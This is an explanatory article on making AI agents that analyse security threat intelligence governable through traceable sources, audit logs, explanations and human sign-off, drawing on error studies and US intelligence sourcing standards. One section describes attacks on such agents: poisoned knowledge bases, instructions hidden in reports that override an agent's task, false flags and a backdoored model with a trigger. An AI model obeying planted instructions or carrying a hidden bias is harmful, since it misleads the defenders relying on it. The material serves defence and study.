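# Audit trails, source attribution and explainability for AI agents that analyse security threat intelligence

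## What does a threat intelligence agent do, and what keeps it governable?

Threat intelligence is the work of finding out who attacks computer systems, how they do it, and what defenders should do about it. It borrows its methods from national security agencies. IEEE's *Cyber threat intelligence* explains that those agencies studied troop movements and procurement records, while security analysts study samples of malicious software, network records, criminal forums and the findings from earlier break-ins. A list of malicious internet addresses is only data, because intelligence also requires an assessment of which attacker is likely to target a given organisation, by what means, and what the organisation should protect first. The glossary entry *threat intelligence* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly requires the information to provide the context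 needed for a decision.

Security teams now give parts of this work to agents. An agent is a language model that plans steps, calls tools such as search engines and databases, and acts on the results with little supervision. Agents appeal to these teams mostly because of the volume of advisories that arrive every day from software vendors, paid services and public feeds. Adobe's *Building an agentic AI-powered threat intelligence platform* reports that working through a critical advisory by hand can take days of reading, extracting technical details and searching company systems for them. Adobe says its agents run the search in minutes. People who mostly have not seen the evidence then block traffic or call in colleagues based on the agents' output. The design of the agent and the process around it determines whether they can check the conclusion, correct it and answer for it later.

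### From an alert to a decision

*Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) divides threat intelligence work into four stages. In contextualisation, analysts take a raw observation, such as a suspicious line in a network log, and add what is already known about which malware has used the address before, which vulnerability the traffic fits and the order of events. In attribution, they name the attacker by comparing the techniques, infrastructure and habits, such as language or working patterns, with profiles of known groups. In prediction, they forecast what that attacker will do next and to whom. In mitigation, they use these findings to advise on which patches to install first, which detection rules to write and which connections to block.

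In their worked example, a healthcare network sends suspicious traffic to newly registered domains associated with QakBot, a family of malicious software. The security team matches the traffic to known control servries, retrieves earlier reports, and links QakBot's reuse of infrastructure to a group called TA577. From past cases, the team predicts that the attackers will move on to Cobalt Strike, a commercial intrusion tool that criminals also use, and eventually to ransomware. It therefore writes detection rules and prioritises patching its Exchange mail servers. Each step depends on the one before. If the group is not TA577, the prediction no longer has a basis, and the team may be patching the wrong machines first. This dependence matters in practice because Meng and colleagues found that language models fell well short at all four stages.

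The usual product is a written report. Another glossary entry, NIST's *threat intelligence report*, describes it as prose about the attackers, their methods, and the systems and information they target. IBM's *What is threat intelligence?* lists executives, department heads, and IT and security staff among the people whose questions the work has to answer. A network engineer may block a domain within the hour because of a report, and an executive may change next year's budget, but neither is likely to re-examine the evidence first.

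"Attribution" has two unrelated meanings in this work. Actor attribution means naming the group behind an attack. Source attribution means stating which source each claim rests on, where a claim is the smallest statement in an assessment that can be true or false by itself. An assessment can do one without the other. "TA577 did it", with no reference, is actor attribution without source attribution, even if it is correct. A summary that links every sentence to a published report but does not name the attacker has only source attribution.

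### How the agent works through a case

A fictional hospital's network contacts a newly registered domain, in a situation much like the one that Meng and colleagues describe. The hospital's threat intelligence agent investigates and finds three published reports that name an attacker, "Group A". Reports 2 and 3 only repeat report 1. The agent concludes that Group A is probably responsible.

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, a review of 100 peer-reviewed papers, describe the cycle inside such an agent. It observes the current state, selects an action, executes it, reasons over the result, and goes round again, perhaps many times, before it produces a final output. For the hospital, the run might go like this:

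1. The agent receives a question, from an alert or from an analyst: what is this domain, and who is behind it? The wording already matters, since "which group is behind it" presumes that some known group is.
2. It retrieves material. It searches published reports and the hospital's own records, and copies passages into its context window, the stretch of text that the model can take in at one time. Whatever the search misses can play no part in the answer unless a later search turns it up.
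3. It calls tools. One request fetches the date on which somebody registered the domain; another searches the hospital's network logs for other machines that contacted it. Each result can change the next request.
4. It keeps notes. Long runs outgrow the context window, so many agents store intermediate findings outside it, and some reuse them in later cases. A note that reads "three reports name Group A" has already lost the fact that two of the reports are copies. Nie and colleagues recommend that agents store each fact together with its origin, the tool that produced it, the time of observation and whether anyone has validated it.
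5. It drafts the assessment. "The network contacted the domain" is an observation that anybody with the network logs can confirm. "Group A is probably responsible" is a judgment. The "probably" expresses likelihood; how good the basis for the judgment is, which analysts call confidence, is a separate matter and needs its own statement.
6. Somebody, or some automatic rule, releases the draft to the people who will use it.

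A wrong sentence caught before release can be fixed with an edit, but after release the hospital may already have acted on it.

### Agents that advise and agents that act

According to Adobe, its platform mostly does the early part of this work. It monitors dozens of sources, and a language model extracts indicators from each new advisory. Indicators are technical traces of an attack, such as an internet address, a domain name or a file fingerprint. The platform adds context to them, checks their reputation and searches records from individual machines, email, cloud systems and logins in parallel. Matches go into a structured report for the security analysts, who investigate and respond. The platform also rechecks old indicators that at first matched nothing, in case a trace turns up late. Adobe suggests running such a system beside existing processes at first, so that a team can learn how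 far to trust it. This is sensible, especially since Adobe makes claims about speed but reports no measurements of accuracy.

Microsoft sells an agent closer to the hospital's. Microsoft's *Threat Intelligence Briefing Agent (standalone experience)* presents it as a way to reduce the work of collecting information from many feeds and tools, filtering and correlating it, and working out which risks concern the organisation before a report is written. Microsoft says the briefings are available in its Security Copilot product or can be emailed directly to the chief information security officer. If no analyst reads the briefing before it is sent, that executive is the first person who could catch an error, and is probably not the best person to do so.

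Both of these systems leave the response to people, but other agents respond themselves. Nie and colleagues stress how much the risk differs between an agent that summarises alerts and one that patches live code or changes access permissions. Their review includes a cloud defence system that combines anomaly detection with automated countermeasures. If the hospital's agent had such powers, it could block the new domain immediately. That would help if the domain belonged to an attacker, but if it belonged to the company that hosts the hospital's laboratory software, test results would stop arriving before any analyst had a chance to object.

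The line between advising and acting is not always clear, though. Microsoft also offers an agent that sorts security alerts into real attacks and false alarms without step-by-step human input, so that analysts can concentrate on the real ones. This agent can do harm without blocking anything, because an attack that it files as a false alarm may get no human attention. Controls on an agent should therefore cover what it causes people to ignore as well as what it changes.

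Research so far has focused mostly on making agents independent. Nie and colleagues found fully autonomous workflows in 95% of the papers they reviewed. Only 8% described people "on the loop", who monitor the agent or review its main results, and 5% described people "in the loop", whose input the agent needs at particular decision points. (The shares add up to more than 100% because one paper can fall under several headings.) Explicit layers that constrain or filter what the agent does appeared in 13%. The reviewers conclude that "autonomy has outpaced governance". These figures are weak evidence about how hospitals or banks run their agents, because they describe research systems, many of them run on benchmarks where analysts had no reason to be present. They do suggest that buyers should not expect an agent's design to include controls. There is even less evidence on actor attribution,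 since only 5% of the papers deal with linking an attack to a responsible actor, campaign or technique, compared with 19% that deal with assembling threat intelligence.

### Four abilities, four features

A threat intelligence agent is governable when the people responsible for its conclusions can find what a conclusion rests on, reconstruct what the agent did, understand why it reached the conclusion, and stop or correct the conclusion before anyone uses it. These abilities require, respectively, traceable sources, an audit log, an explanation and a human sign-off. Measuring the accuracy of the agent's answers can't replace these features because, as Nie and colleagues point out, success at the final task doesn't show whether the agent used its evidence faithfully or stayed within its permissions.

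Vendors tend to describe these features with general words such as "transparent" and "auditable", so a buyer can easily get one and assume the others are included. The hospital case shows how a product can have one of these features without the others.

Suppose the agent's draft links to all three reports. An analyst can open them and see that reports 2 and 3 repeat report 1, which changes how much weight the three deserve together. But the draft lists only the sources the agent chose to cite. If the search had also returned a report naming a different group, and the agent had dropped it, the analyst could not tell from the draft. The same limit applies to more elaborate systems. Nie and colleagues describe Cognitive SOC, a research system for security operations centres in which one agent sorts alerts, another gathers context and a third writes an account of the incident. The system links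 claims to public references such as ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques, and reached 99.6% "evidence linkage" on 1,000 alerts. A reader can follow such a link to look up a technique, but the link alone does not show which other techniques the system considered for that alert.

The analyst needs an audit log for that, a time-ordered record of what the agent read, called and produced, and what permissions it had. In the hospital's log, she could find the search, every result it returned, the domain lookup and the successive drafts, but she would still not know why the agent wrote "probably". The log might show that the agent opened report 3 and produced the conclusion a minute later. That could happen whether the agent took the reports for three independent findings or noticed the copying and found report 1 convincing by itself. Microsoft describes automatically generated notes that analysts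 can review and edit before saving, and says they strengthen auditability. These notes may well help a colleague on the next shift, but because a person can rewrite them before they are saved, they are an account of the investigation rather than a log. A dispute over what happened would need a record that the parties to it cannot alter.

An explanation adds what the log lacks, which is an argument for the agent's conclusion. The hospital's agent might write, "Three separate reports name Group A, so Group A is probably responsible." This is a justification, an argument from evidence to conclusion that a reader can assess without knowing how the model works. Whether the stated reason is the one that actually influenced the model is a separate question, called faithfulness. The explanation is useful because it exposes the agent's mistake, which is calling the reports separate. But a reader has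 to open the reports to see that they aren't, so the explanation needs to come with its sources. An explanation also doesn't prevent people from acting on a wrong conclusion. If the agent sends both to the network team at three in the morning, the team may spend hours searching for Group A's usual tools before an analyst reads the argument and finds the flaw.

Sign-off, the feature that can hold a conclusion back, is a named person's recorded decision to accept, change or reject the conclusion before others use it. If the agent can block or change systems, sign-off must also come before it acts. Sign-off depends on the other features more than they depend on it. If the hospital's analyst sees only the line "Group A is probably responsible" and a button marked "approve", she can press the button and the system will store her name and the time. The hospital can then hold her answerable for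 the conclusion, but her approval didn't check the assessment, because she had no way of learning that reports 2 and 3 were copies.

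## What errors do these agents make?

The hospital's agent counted one report three times. Meng and colleagues catalogued mistakes like this across all of threat intelligence work. They built 28 tasks, each with 900 to 4,100 cases, from four existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions with known answers) and public sources such as vendors' security advisories and the US National Vulnerability Database. They rewrote multiple-choice questions as scenarios, so that a model had to work out, for instance, which attack technique a suspicious log entry pointed to. They tested eight general-purpose models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, and seven models adapted for security work.

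Many of the tasks have no single right answer, so the researchers first decided what counted as a failure. They scored each output by its similarity to an authoritative reference, grouped outputs with similar scores, and inspected a few from each group by hand to find the score below which outputs failed. People then listed the causes of a small sample of failures. A language model matched the remaining failures to those causes, and people added new causes for those that didn't fit, until every failure had a cause. To produce the final labels, four language models classified each failure independently, then again after seeing one another's labels. People decided the cases where the labels differed or changed between rounds, fewer than 1.8% of the total.

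Meng and colleagues rejected the common practice of using one language model as the only judge, although it would have cost less, because models tend to rationalise their own outputs and overlook contradictions. When they tested GPT-5 in this role, it attributed 14.38% of cases to over-reliance on memorised patterns, compared with 7.64% for human annotators. It identified patterns that sounded plausible in general but that the incident didn't support. The mixed procedure came closer to the human figure, at 10.02%, but people never review an error that all four models share. The comparison with human annotators also covers only the overall shares, which could be similar even if individual cases were classified differently.

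### Wrong links, conflicting sources and unfamiliar attacks

The failures fall into three types. One is spurious correlation, in which the model mistakes a superficial match for a real connection. Cyber-Zero, one of the security models, examined suspicious traffic leaving an Eastern European financial network and linked it to QakBot because the indicators looked similar. The attackers were using the infrastructure of IcedID, a different malware family. Models can make the same error with lists, such as Microsoft's monthly security bulletin, which covers many vulnerabilities. When GPT-5 was given a bulletin and a report of attacks exploiting one of the vulnerabilities listed, it concluded that the same campaign had exploited them all.

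Contradictory knowledge errors occur when sources disagree and the model picks the wrong one or blends them. An agent that combined several feeds about one incident blamed two different groups, TA577 and TA551. In 2021, after attackers broke into Microsoft Exchange mail servers, the patches fully dealt with the threat according to some advisories, but according to others the attackers' backdoors survived patching. Because of this conflict, a system built on the Qwen model gave false assurance about the patches. A hospital that relied on that answer could patch its servers without removing the attackers' access.

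Constrained generalisation means falling back on familiar patterns when an attack is new or rare. After attackers exploited a vulnerability in Microsoft Outlook, Cyber-Zero's answer centred on Cobalt Strike, although the attackers had already moved to BumbleBee, a newer program for installing malware.

These errors also build on each other. Meng and colleagues describe an analysis of the 2023 attack on the file-transfer software MOVEit in which each stage treated the previous stage's guess as fact. The analysis first classified the attack as generic web server exploitation. It then attributed the attack to a group called Silence because of a downloader found in it, though later evidence pointed only to a group called Cl0p. Finally, it forecast the damage of an ordinary single-victim ransomware case and missed the spread through suppliers to organisations such as the BBC.

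| Failure type | General models | Security agents |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 20.42% | 11.64% |
| Contradictory knowledge | 35.93% | 26.35% |
| Constrained generalisation | 33.72% | 31.05% |

The percentages are shares of all cases in the evaluation dataset, including the successful ones. One case can show several types of failure, so adding up a column doesn't give the overall failure rate. For the general models, that rate could be anywhere from 36%, if the types overlapped as much as possible, to 90%, if they never overlapped.

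The column for security agents needs more caution. The paper gives 17.67% for one subtype of spurious correlation, mistaking shared circumstances for a causal link, but only 11.64% for the whole type. At least one of these figures must be wrong, and the agents' apparent advantage on this type may be mostly an error. Some of the seven "agents", such as Foundation-Sec-8B, are language models with extra training in security rather than systems that plan and call tools. The test instructions also forbade all the models to search beyond the supplied documents, so the ratios measure how well models weigh evidence they are given. The ratios don't show that specialised models are better overall. GPT-5 picked the right group from a list of candidates in 89% of cases, compared with 77% for the best specialised model.

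Better handling of sources reduces some of these errors. Meng and colleagues attached dates to the retrieved evidence, grouped conflicting reports by source, and required the model to explain how it had resolved any conflict. With the full set of fixes, general models' confusion between old and new evidence fell from 17.53% of cases to 2.55%. Failures on unfamiliar attacks fell by a smaller proportion, from 28.26% to 11.25% in the security models. The same team devised the categories, the fixes and the measurements, so an independent test might find smaller gains. The difference between the two results is still plausible, since labelling old reports more carefully can't supply information about an attack that nobody has described.

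### Missed facts in full-length reports

Models make mistakes even when reading a single report, which is easier than weighing several against each other. Earlier studies reported that 83% to 89% of the items models extracted were correct, but they used sentences and paragraphs of roughly 20 to 100 words. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) used 350 real reports on 86 groups, averaging 3,009 words each. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 to extract the group, the start date of its campaign, the vulnerabilities it exploited and its attack vector (how it got in).

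Precision is the share of extracted items that are correct, and recall is the share of correct items that the model finds. Without examples in the prompt or extra training, the three models scored as follows:

| Item | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Group | 0.87–0.89 | 0.87–0.89 |
| Campaign (group and start date) | 0.72–0.77 | 0.72–0.77 |
| Vulnerabilities | 0.67–0.72 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Attack vector | 0.53–0.68 | 0.74–0.83 |

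Even the best model missed one vulnerability in ten, and more than a quarter of the vulnerabilities the models listed were wrong. Mezzi and colleagues attribute these errors to background material in the reports. A report on one attack often mentions other groups that used the same methods, or other attacks by the same group, and the models confuse these with the attack in question.

Adding examples to the prompt or training the models further had mixed effects. Extra training cut GPT-4o's precision on group names from 0.87 to 0.68, but raised Gemini's precision on attack vectors from 0.68 to 0.89. A team that trains a model on its own reports should therefore retest it on every kind of item, because a gain on one can hide a loss on another.

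The models did much worse from memory. Given only a group's name and description, they named the right country in 70% to 78% of cases but recalled at most 17% of the vulnerabilities the group had exploited. When an agent fills a gap in a report from memory, the result can look just like a sentence taken from a source, which is a good reason to ask for a source for each claim.

The researchers also asked the models each question ten times, with the settings fixed to make the answers as repeatable as possible. The resulting intervals for the average scores were at most 0.02 wide for extraction and 0.06 for answers from memory. The researchers call the models inconsistent on this basis, which seems harsh for extraction, but an average can hide changes that matter. If one run lists a vulnerability that the hospital has and misses one that it doesn't have, and the next run does the reverse, the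 score stays the same but the patching plan changes.

### Probabilities that do not match the results

A security team that can't check every answer might check only those that the model rates as doubtful. This works only if the model is calibrated, which means that its probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the answers to which a calibrated model gives a probability of 0.9, about 90% are correct. In symbols, for every probability *p*:

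P(the answer is correct | the model gives it probability *p*) = *p*

Suppose the hospital's agent has named the attacker in 20 past cases. It gave ten of the names a probability of 0.9, and six of those turned out to be right. It gave the other ten 0.6, and again six were right. The second set is perfectly calibrated, while the first is off by 0.3. Expected calibration error averages these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each set:

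(10/20) × |0.6 − 0.9| + (10/20) × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.15

If the hospital releases every name rated above 0.85 without review, it releases ten names, and four of them are wrong.

When GPT-4o extracted group names, its error was 0.16, about the same as this imaginary agent's. Mezzi and colleagues found larger errors for campaigns (0.25) and vulnerabilities (0.28). Extra training almost doubled the error for campaigns, to 0.48. They could test only GPT-4o, because the other two models did not provide the probabilities needed.

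Expected calibration error does not show whether a model's probabilities are too high or too low. The researchers describe the models as overconfident, and in at least one case their numbers strongly support this. After extra training, GPT-4o recalled none of the vulnerabilities that groups had exploited, yet its calibration error on that task was 0.91. With no correct answers, an error that large means the wrong answers had probabilities of around 0.9.

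Software often labels such a number "confidence", but analysts would call it a likelihood. The hospital's agent might give "Group A" a probability of 0.9 based on one report and two copies of it. Better calibration across many cases would not show that this probability rests on a single report.

### From choosing articles to drafting the report

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Microsoft, tested models in *CyberThreat-Eval* on the daily work of a threat intelligence team at a large technology company. The benchmark covers the analysis of publicly available (open-source) reports and follows the analysts' sequence of choosing articles, searching for more and drafting. They object to multiple-choice tests because analysts hardly ever name an attacker by picking from a list. This is a reason for caution about the 89% that GPT-5 scored on such a test.

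The team's experts had marked which of 488 articles deserved further work. The models found at least 91% of those, but only 27% to 40% of the articles they accepted were relevant, so analysts would still spend most of their reading time on irrelevant articles. In the search stage, GPT-4o found an average of 3.5 web pages per incident that added something new, while a version with extra security training found 0.4. With fewer pages, analysts have less to read but are also less likely to see a report that contradicts the others.

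Drafting produced the most worrying errors. Between 69% and 88% of the indicators the models extracted were correct. In one case, a model mistook a commit ID, which labels a saved version of program code, for the fingerprint of a malicious file. Both are long strings of letters and digits, and a defender who trusted the draft could search the network for a file that doesn't exist. When the models matched the attackers' behaviour to the ATT&CK catalogue of techniques, at most 35% of their matches were correct, and they found at most 23% of the correct matches. Their accounts of how an attack happened were better, and more reliably sourced, than their accounts of who was behind it.

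GPT-4o graded these descriptions, a practice Meng and colleagues rejected. Chen and colleagues report more than 95% agreement between the grader and human experts on about 100 articles, after two rounds of adjusting the grader's instructions. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because grading a text against detailed criteria is simpler than diagnosing why a model went wrong. However, the scores of o3-mini and the further-trained GPT-4o for describing attackers match to within 0.001 on all six criteria, which looks more like a copying error than a coincidence.

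The company's own agent adds searches, expert feedback and checks against outside databases such as VirusTotal, which collects antivirus results. The paper claims that this raises the precision of extracted indicators by 26 percentage points, but its results table shows gains of only about 2 to 5 points. Such checks are worth having, though on these numbers they leave most of the wrong indicators in place. The agent also pointed out that many MikroTik routers had shipped with a blank administrator password, which an expert had missed after reading several articles on the case.

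The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls this benchmark the most realistic evaluation it reviewed, but notes that the data come from a single organisation. Another limitation is the age of the models. Chen and colleagues published in March 2026, but GPT-4o and o3-mini are older than the GPT-5 that Meng and colleagues tested, and none of the three studies includes a model released in 2026. *SecRespond* (2026) does, with Claude Opus 4.6 among others, but it tests how agents respond after a break-in, which overlaps only partly with threat intelligence. Newer models probably extract facts more accurately, so the error rates above may be out of date. Errors caused by conflicting reports are harder to fix with a newer model, because the conflict is in the evidence.

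### When somebody plants the error

Mezzi and colleagues left attackers out of their study, arguing that the models caused enough problems without them. But the attackers a threat intelligence agent investigates have reason to mislead it, and some can publish in the sources it reads. *AuthRank* (2025) warns that open threat feeds can carry falsified reports, manipulated indicators and harmful defensive advice. An agent that follows references between documents may move from one false source to another and treat each as support for the last. *AuthRank* proposes scoring sources by their credibility, which should help against an unknown website but less when a respected publisher has been fooled.

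False material does more lasting damage once it enters a knowledge base, the collection of documents that an agent searches in case after case. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) examines whether a single false write-up in a public source can change what a security agent does, and why models adopt some false claims and reject others. Its experiments test three families of models in two generations on 11 training challenges and 11 real vulnerabilities. These are technical puzzles rather than assessments of attackers, so the results may not apply directly to threat intelligence. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), on agents in healthcare, warns that a false entry can spread from one agent to others when they use a knowledge base as shared memory. The hospital's agent could cause the same problem for itself without any attacker if it reused its note about the three reports in a later case.

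A document can also contain instructions. A language model receives its task and the documents as text and doesn't reliably keep the two apart, so a sentence hidden in a report can act as a command. The agent might then ignore a source or call a tool its task didn't require. Filters help, but *Why Trust Your Agent?* cites an experiment in which more than 10% of attempts to override an agent's instructions still succeeded against several layers of defence. The figure is second-hand and depends on the attacks the experimenters chose. Even so, an attacker who can plant many documents needs only one attempt to work.

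Attackers sometimes plant false flags, which are traces that point to another group, such as text copied from that group's tools, so that investigators will blame that group. Meng and colleagues tested whether models could recognise such traces. GPT-5 did best, with an F1 score of 0.68 (F1 combines precision and recall, and the maximum is 1), and the weakest model scored 0.29. In one pair of real intrusions, the automated analysis merged two groups into one attacker. Both groups had used the same publicly available attack script and, for a while, the same hosting service, and one had deliberately imitated the other's habits.

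A consistency check raised the scores for spotting false flags by between 0.07 and 0.12. The check changes details that shouldn't affect the conclusion, such as the date or the victim's industry, and flags any conclusion that changes as a result. It can catch a model that names a group because of the victim's industry, but it doesn't change the attack techniques, which a skilled imitator copies.

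Conscia's *How AI agents could make threat attribution harder* argues that AI will make false flags easier, because an attacker could tell an agent to imitate another group's techniques, naming habits and timing in every intrusion. AI might also mislead investigators unintentionally, since two unrelated attackers who use the same tool may leave the same traces if the tool used the same methods for both. Conscia is a security vendor and offers no data, but the argument is plausible, and it is a reason to doubt any agent that identifies attackers mainly by their techniques. The article suggests giving more weight to whom attackers target and what information they look for. A single hospital sees too few attacks to judge such patterns and would depend on larger organisations to do so.

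Someone could also tamper with the model itself. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) demonstrated the risk with a deliberately biased model that handled security alerts. The alerts were artificial and all had the same structure, so the experiment shows that the attack is possible, but not how well it would work in a real security team. The paper also raises, for future work, the harder problem of a bias that stays hidden during testing and appears only after a certain trigger.

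### Which feature could expose which error?

The table below shows which of four features could reveal each error: traceable sources, the audit log, the explanation and sign-off. These features don't guarantee detection, because a link may lead to a source that doesn't support the claim, and a reviewer may approve a visible mistake. For some errors, all four can work properly and still reveal nothing. If the hospital's agent relies on a convincing fabricated report, the link leads to that report, the log shows that the agent read it, the argument follows from it, and the analyst has no reason to object.

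| Error | Feature that could expose it | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent counts copies as separate reports | Traceable sources | Somebody opens the reports, or the agent records where each one got its information |
| It lists a commit ID as a file fingerprint | Traceable sources | The link leads to the exact passage |
| It relies on outdated evidence | Traceable sources | Each source carries a date |
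| It takes a superficial match for a connection | Explanation | The agent states the match, and the analyst asks who else fits it |
| It applies an old pattern to a new attack | Explanation, then sign-off | The reviewer knows about the newer attacks |
| It gives advice that doesn't suit the organisation's systems | Sign-off | The reviewer knows those systems |
| It leaves a conflicting report out of the draft | Audit log | The log keeps every search result, including unused ones |
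| It misses a fact in a report that it read | Traceable sources or audit log, in part | Somebody reads the report again |
| It gives a different answer on a second run | Audit log | The team repeats the question and compares the runs |
| It follows an instruction hidden in a document | Audit log | The log keeps the document's text and the agent's next actions |
| It gives probabilities that are too high | None in a single case | The team compares many past judgments with what turned out to be true |
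| Its search never finds an important report | None | Somebody searches independently |
| It trusts a convincing fabricated report | None | Contradicting evidence comes from elsewhere |
| It falls for a skilful false flag | None | New evidence appears, often from an organisation that sees more attacks |
| The model has a hidden bias that only a trigger reveals | None reliably | Somebody happens to find the trigger, or a different model reaches another conclusion |

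## How is a conclusion traced back to its sources?

The hospital's agent counted one report three times because its notes didn't record where each report got its information. Government intelligence agencies face the same problem, and US agencies have published detailed rules on citing sources. Many of these rules would also work in a hospital.

### What US intelligence agencies require

The main rule is *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 206 (ICD 206). It comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, and it covers finished assessments that an agency sends to outside readers. A separate ODNI directive, *Analytic Standards* (2022), covers the quality of the reasoning.

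Under ICD 206, an analyst must add a numbered endnote whenever the text names a source or when a judgment, an estimate, an alternative hypothesis or a statement of confidence depends on one. The sentence "Group A is probably responsible" doesn't name a source, but it needs an endnote because it depends on report 1. The endnote lists the source's producer, date and title, the page cited, and an identifier that lets a reader find the source. If a reader who opens the source still wouldn't see why it matters, the analyst must explain the connection in the text. For example, the registration date of the hospital's suspicious domain means little until the reader compares it with the network log.

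The endnote should point to the most original source that presents the information in a usable form. This rule alone could have exposed the hospital's mistake, because an agent that traced reports 2 and 3 to their origin would have cited report 1 three times. But the agent has to open report 1 before citing it. If it reads only report 2 and cites report 1 because report 2 mentions it, the trace falsely implies that the agent read report 1.

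ICD 206 also requires a source descriptor when the quality of a source affects a judgment. This is a short note covering details such as the source's closeness to events, the age of its information, its expertise and its possible bias. For report 1, the agent might write: "Security company that sells protection against Group A; examined one customer's network in April; doesn't say how it identified the group." A network engineer who reads only that line learns more about the conclusion than she would from a link alone.

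Each descriptor covers only one source. The directive also "strongly encourages", but does not require, a summary statement about the sources as a group. The summary should identify which sources matter most to the main judgments, and which confirm or contradict each other. *Show Your Work*, Pangea Research's guide to the directive, explains that without a summary, a report can cite fifteen sources, each with a good descriptor, and the reader still won't know whether all fifteen draw on the same data. The summary should probably be compulsory for an agent's reports, because an agent can add citations with almost no effort, and a long list of them looks like strong support.

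The directive discourages such lists. Analysts may put background reading in a separate section, but not just to show how widely they searched. This makes reports easier to read, but it means only the audit log shows what an agent left out.

Some sources change or disappear, so when an analyst cites a web posting, phone conversation or chat transcript, the agency must keep a record of it for at least one year. If an assessment is meant to stay valid for a stated period, the agency keeps the source information for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter. In an emergency, an agency may issue an assessment without full sourcing if it reissues it with the sources within 30 days. A hospital that blocks a domain overnight could use a similar rule, but 30 days would be far too long if the block had cut off its laboratory software.

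ICD 206 requires ODNI to monitor compliance and allows agencies to apply for exemptions, so the text alone doesn't show how well analysts follow it. It is useful to a hospital as a specification that somebody has already thought through.

### Citing AI tools and resold data

Intelligence Community Standard 206-01 (ICS 206-01), which ODNI signed on 2 December 2024, covers how to cite a language model or a commercial database that collects its contents from elsewhere. ICD 206 doesn't explain how to cite either. Federal News Network reports that the standard replaced a 2017 version that was not public. The new one is unclassified, so private companies can use it too.

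According to Pangea Research, the 2017 version didn't mention AI. The new standard requires analysts to describe an AI tool in enough detail for a reader to judge what the tool contributed and how far to trust it. Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a checklist on a personal blog, lists the tool's name, the model version and relevant settings, the origin of the training data, and performance figures such as precision and recall. Chris Rasmussen, an adviser at ODNI, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* that analysts can now cite a score or judgment from an AI system and explain how the system reached it.

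Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, a blog post for the vendor Babel Street, reproduces one of the standard's sample entries for generative AI. The entry names the platform and gives the prompt, which asks for a formal report on the city of Beijing with citations from National Geographic. Readers can see from the entry that a model wrote the text, but they still need the underlying sources. Another person could type the same prompt and get a different report, because companies update their models and many models vary their answers between runs. Asking a model for citations from a magazine also doesn't establish that the report is based on that magazine.

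Pangea Research compares AI tools to human sources. A tool's training data determine what it has access to, and its accuracy rate indicates its reliability. The comparison works for a program that identifies vehicles in satellite images, because the program adds an observation, but it works less well for an agent that summarises reports. The hospital's agent has no observations of Group A, so its draft only repeats what report 1 says about who attacked. If the hospital shares the draft through a feed that other hospitals' agents read, those agents may count it as a fourth report.

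Under ICS 206-01, when a provider isn't the original source of its data, the citation should give the data's creator or owner, where the data are hosted, and what the provider added or changed. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) similarly directs agencies to make reasonable efforts to find out where commercial data originally came from and how they were generated and combined. If those efforts fail, the citation should list the origin as unknown.

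Under the standard, analysts should also cite the most stable location available, such as the original database rather than a social media post about it. MeriTalk adds that agencies may keep outside material for a different period than their own products, which they often keep permanently. An agency may therefore still have an assessment after the evidence for it has been deleted. A hospital can avoid this by deleting the saved sources only when it deletes the assessment.

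### Grading the source and the information

Many analysts use the Admiralty code, a two-character grade that is quicker to write and read than a description in words. British naval intelligence devised it around the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. A letter grades the reliability of the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if nobody can judge it yet. A number grades the credibility of the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if nobody can judge it. Pangea Research's *The Admiralty Code* explains that B2 means the source has a strong record and the information fits other reporting, but nobody has confirmed it independently. SANS, a security training organisation, recommends that threat intelligence teams use the code to test whether their sources are credible.

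The code separates the two grades because a reliable source can pass on a doubtful claim. The company behind report 1 might deserve a B for its record but only a 3 for its claim about Group A.

The code already contains the test that the hospital's agent failed. *From Unreliable Sources*, a philosophical critique of how intelligence services judge testimony, quotes an older NATO definition under which information earns a 1 only if it certainly comes from a different source than the information the analyst already has. Three reports that repeat each other don't meet this condition. But if the agent gives the claim a 1 anyway, the reader sees only "B1", and she can't discover the mistake from that grade because it doesn't identify the confirming source.

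*From Unreliable Sources* cites reports that most sources get a B2, perhaps because this grade makes the information sound valuable without sounding overconfident. Analysts can interpret "usually reliable" differently, and the code has no rule for weighing a B3 against a C2. A source can also be reliable on one subject and not on another. For example, a company that is excellent at analysing malicious software may be poor at identifying who wrote it.

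People also have trouble using the two grades separately. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) describe earlier studies in which analysts mostly assigned matching pairs, such as A1, B2 or C3. In one of these studies, from 1975, Samet asked US army captains to use the grades in two tasks. In about a third of cases, their answers in one task conflicted with those in the other or left the order of the grades unclear.

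A language model can grade any website in a second, which makes the basis for the grade more important. If nobody has compared a publisher's past reports with what turned out to be true, the grade should be F, meaning that reliability cannot be judged. If an agent gives Bs to publishers it has not encountered before, the team should ask what those grades are based on.

### What a STIX record carries

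Security products exchange threat intelligence in a standard format called STIX, currently in version 2.1. A STIX file consists of objects. Each object describes either a single thing, such as an indicator, a group or a report, or a relationship between two of these things. Three of the fields an object can have are particularly relevant to tracing sources.

The field `created_by_ref` identifies the person or organisation that created the object, who may not have made the discovery. For example, if a feed provider converts report 1 into STIX, the provider can appear as the creator. The field is optional, partly so that a creator can remain anonymous.

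`confidence` is a number from 0 to 100 for how sure the creator is that the data are correct. The standard includes tables for converting other scales into this number. One covers the Admiralty code's credibility grades, but none covers its letter grades for source reliability, so that information is lost. A single number also can't separate likelihood from what analysts call confidence. An 80 might mean that Group A is 80% likely to control the domain, or that the creator has good evidence for whatever the object asserts.

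`external_references` lists outside sources. Each entry names the source and adds a description, a web address or an identifier. It can also hold a hash of the page's contents, but it has no field for the exact passage or the time of retrieval.

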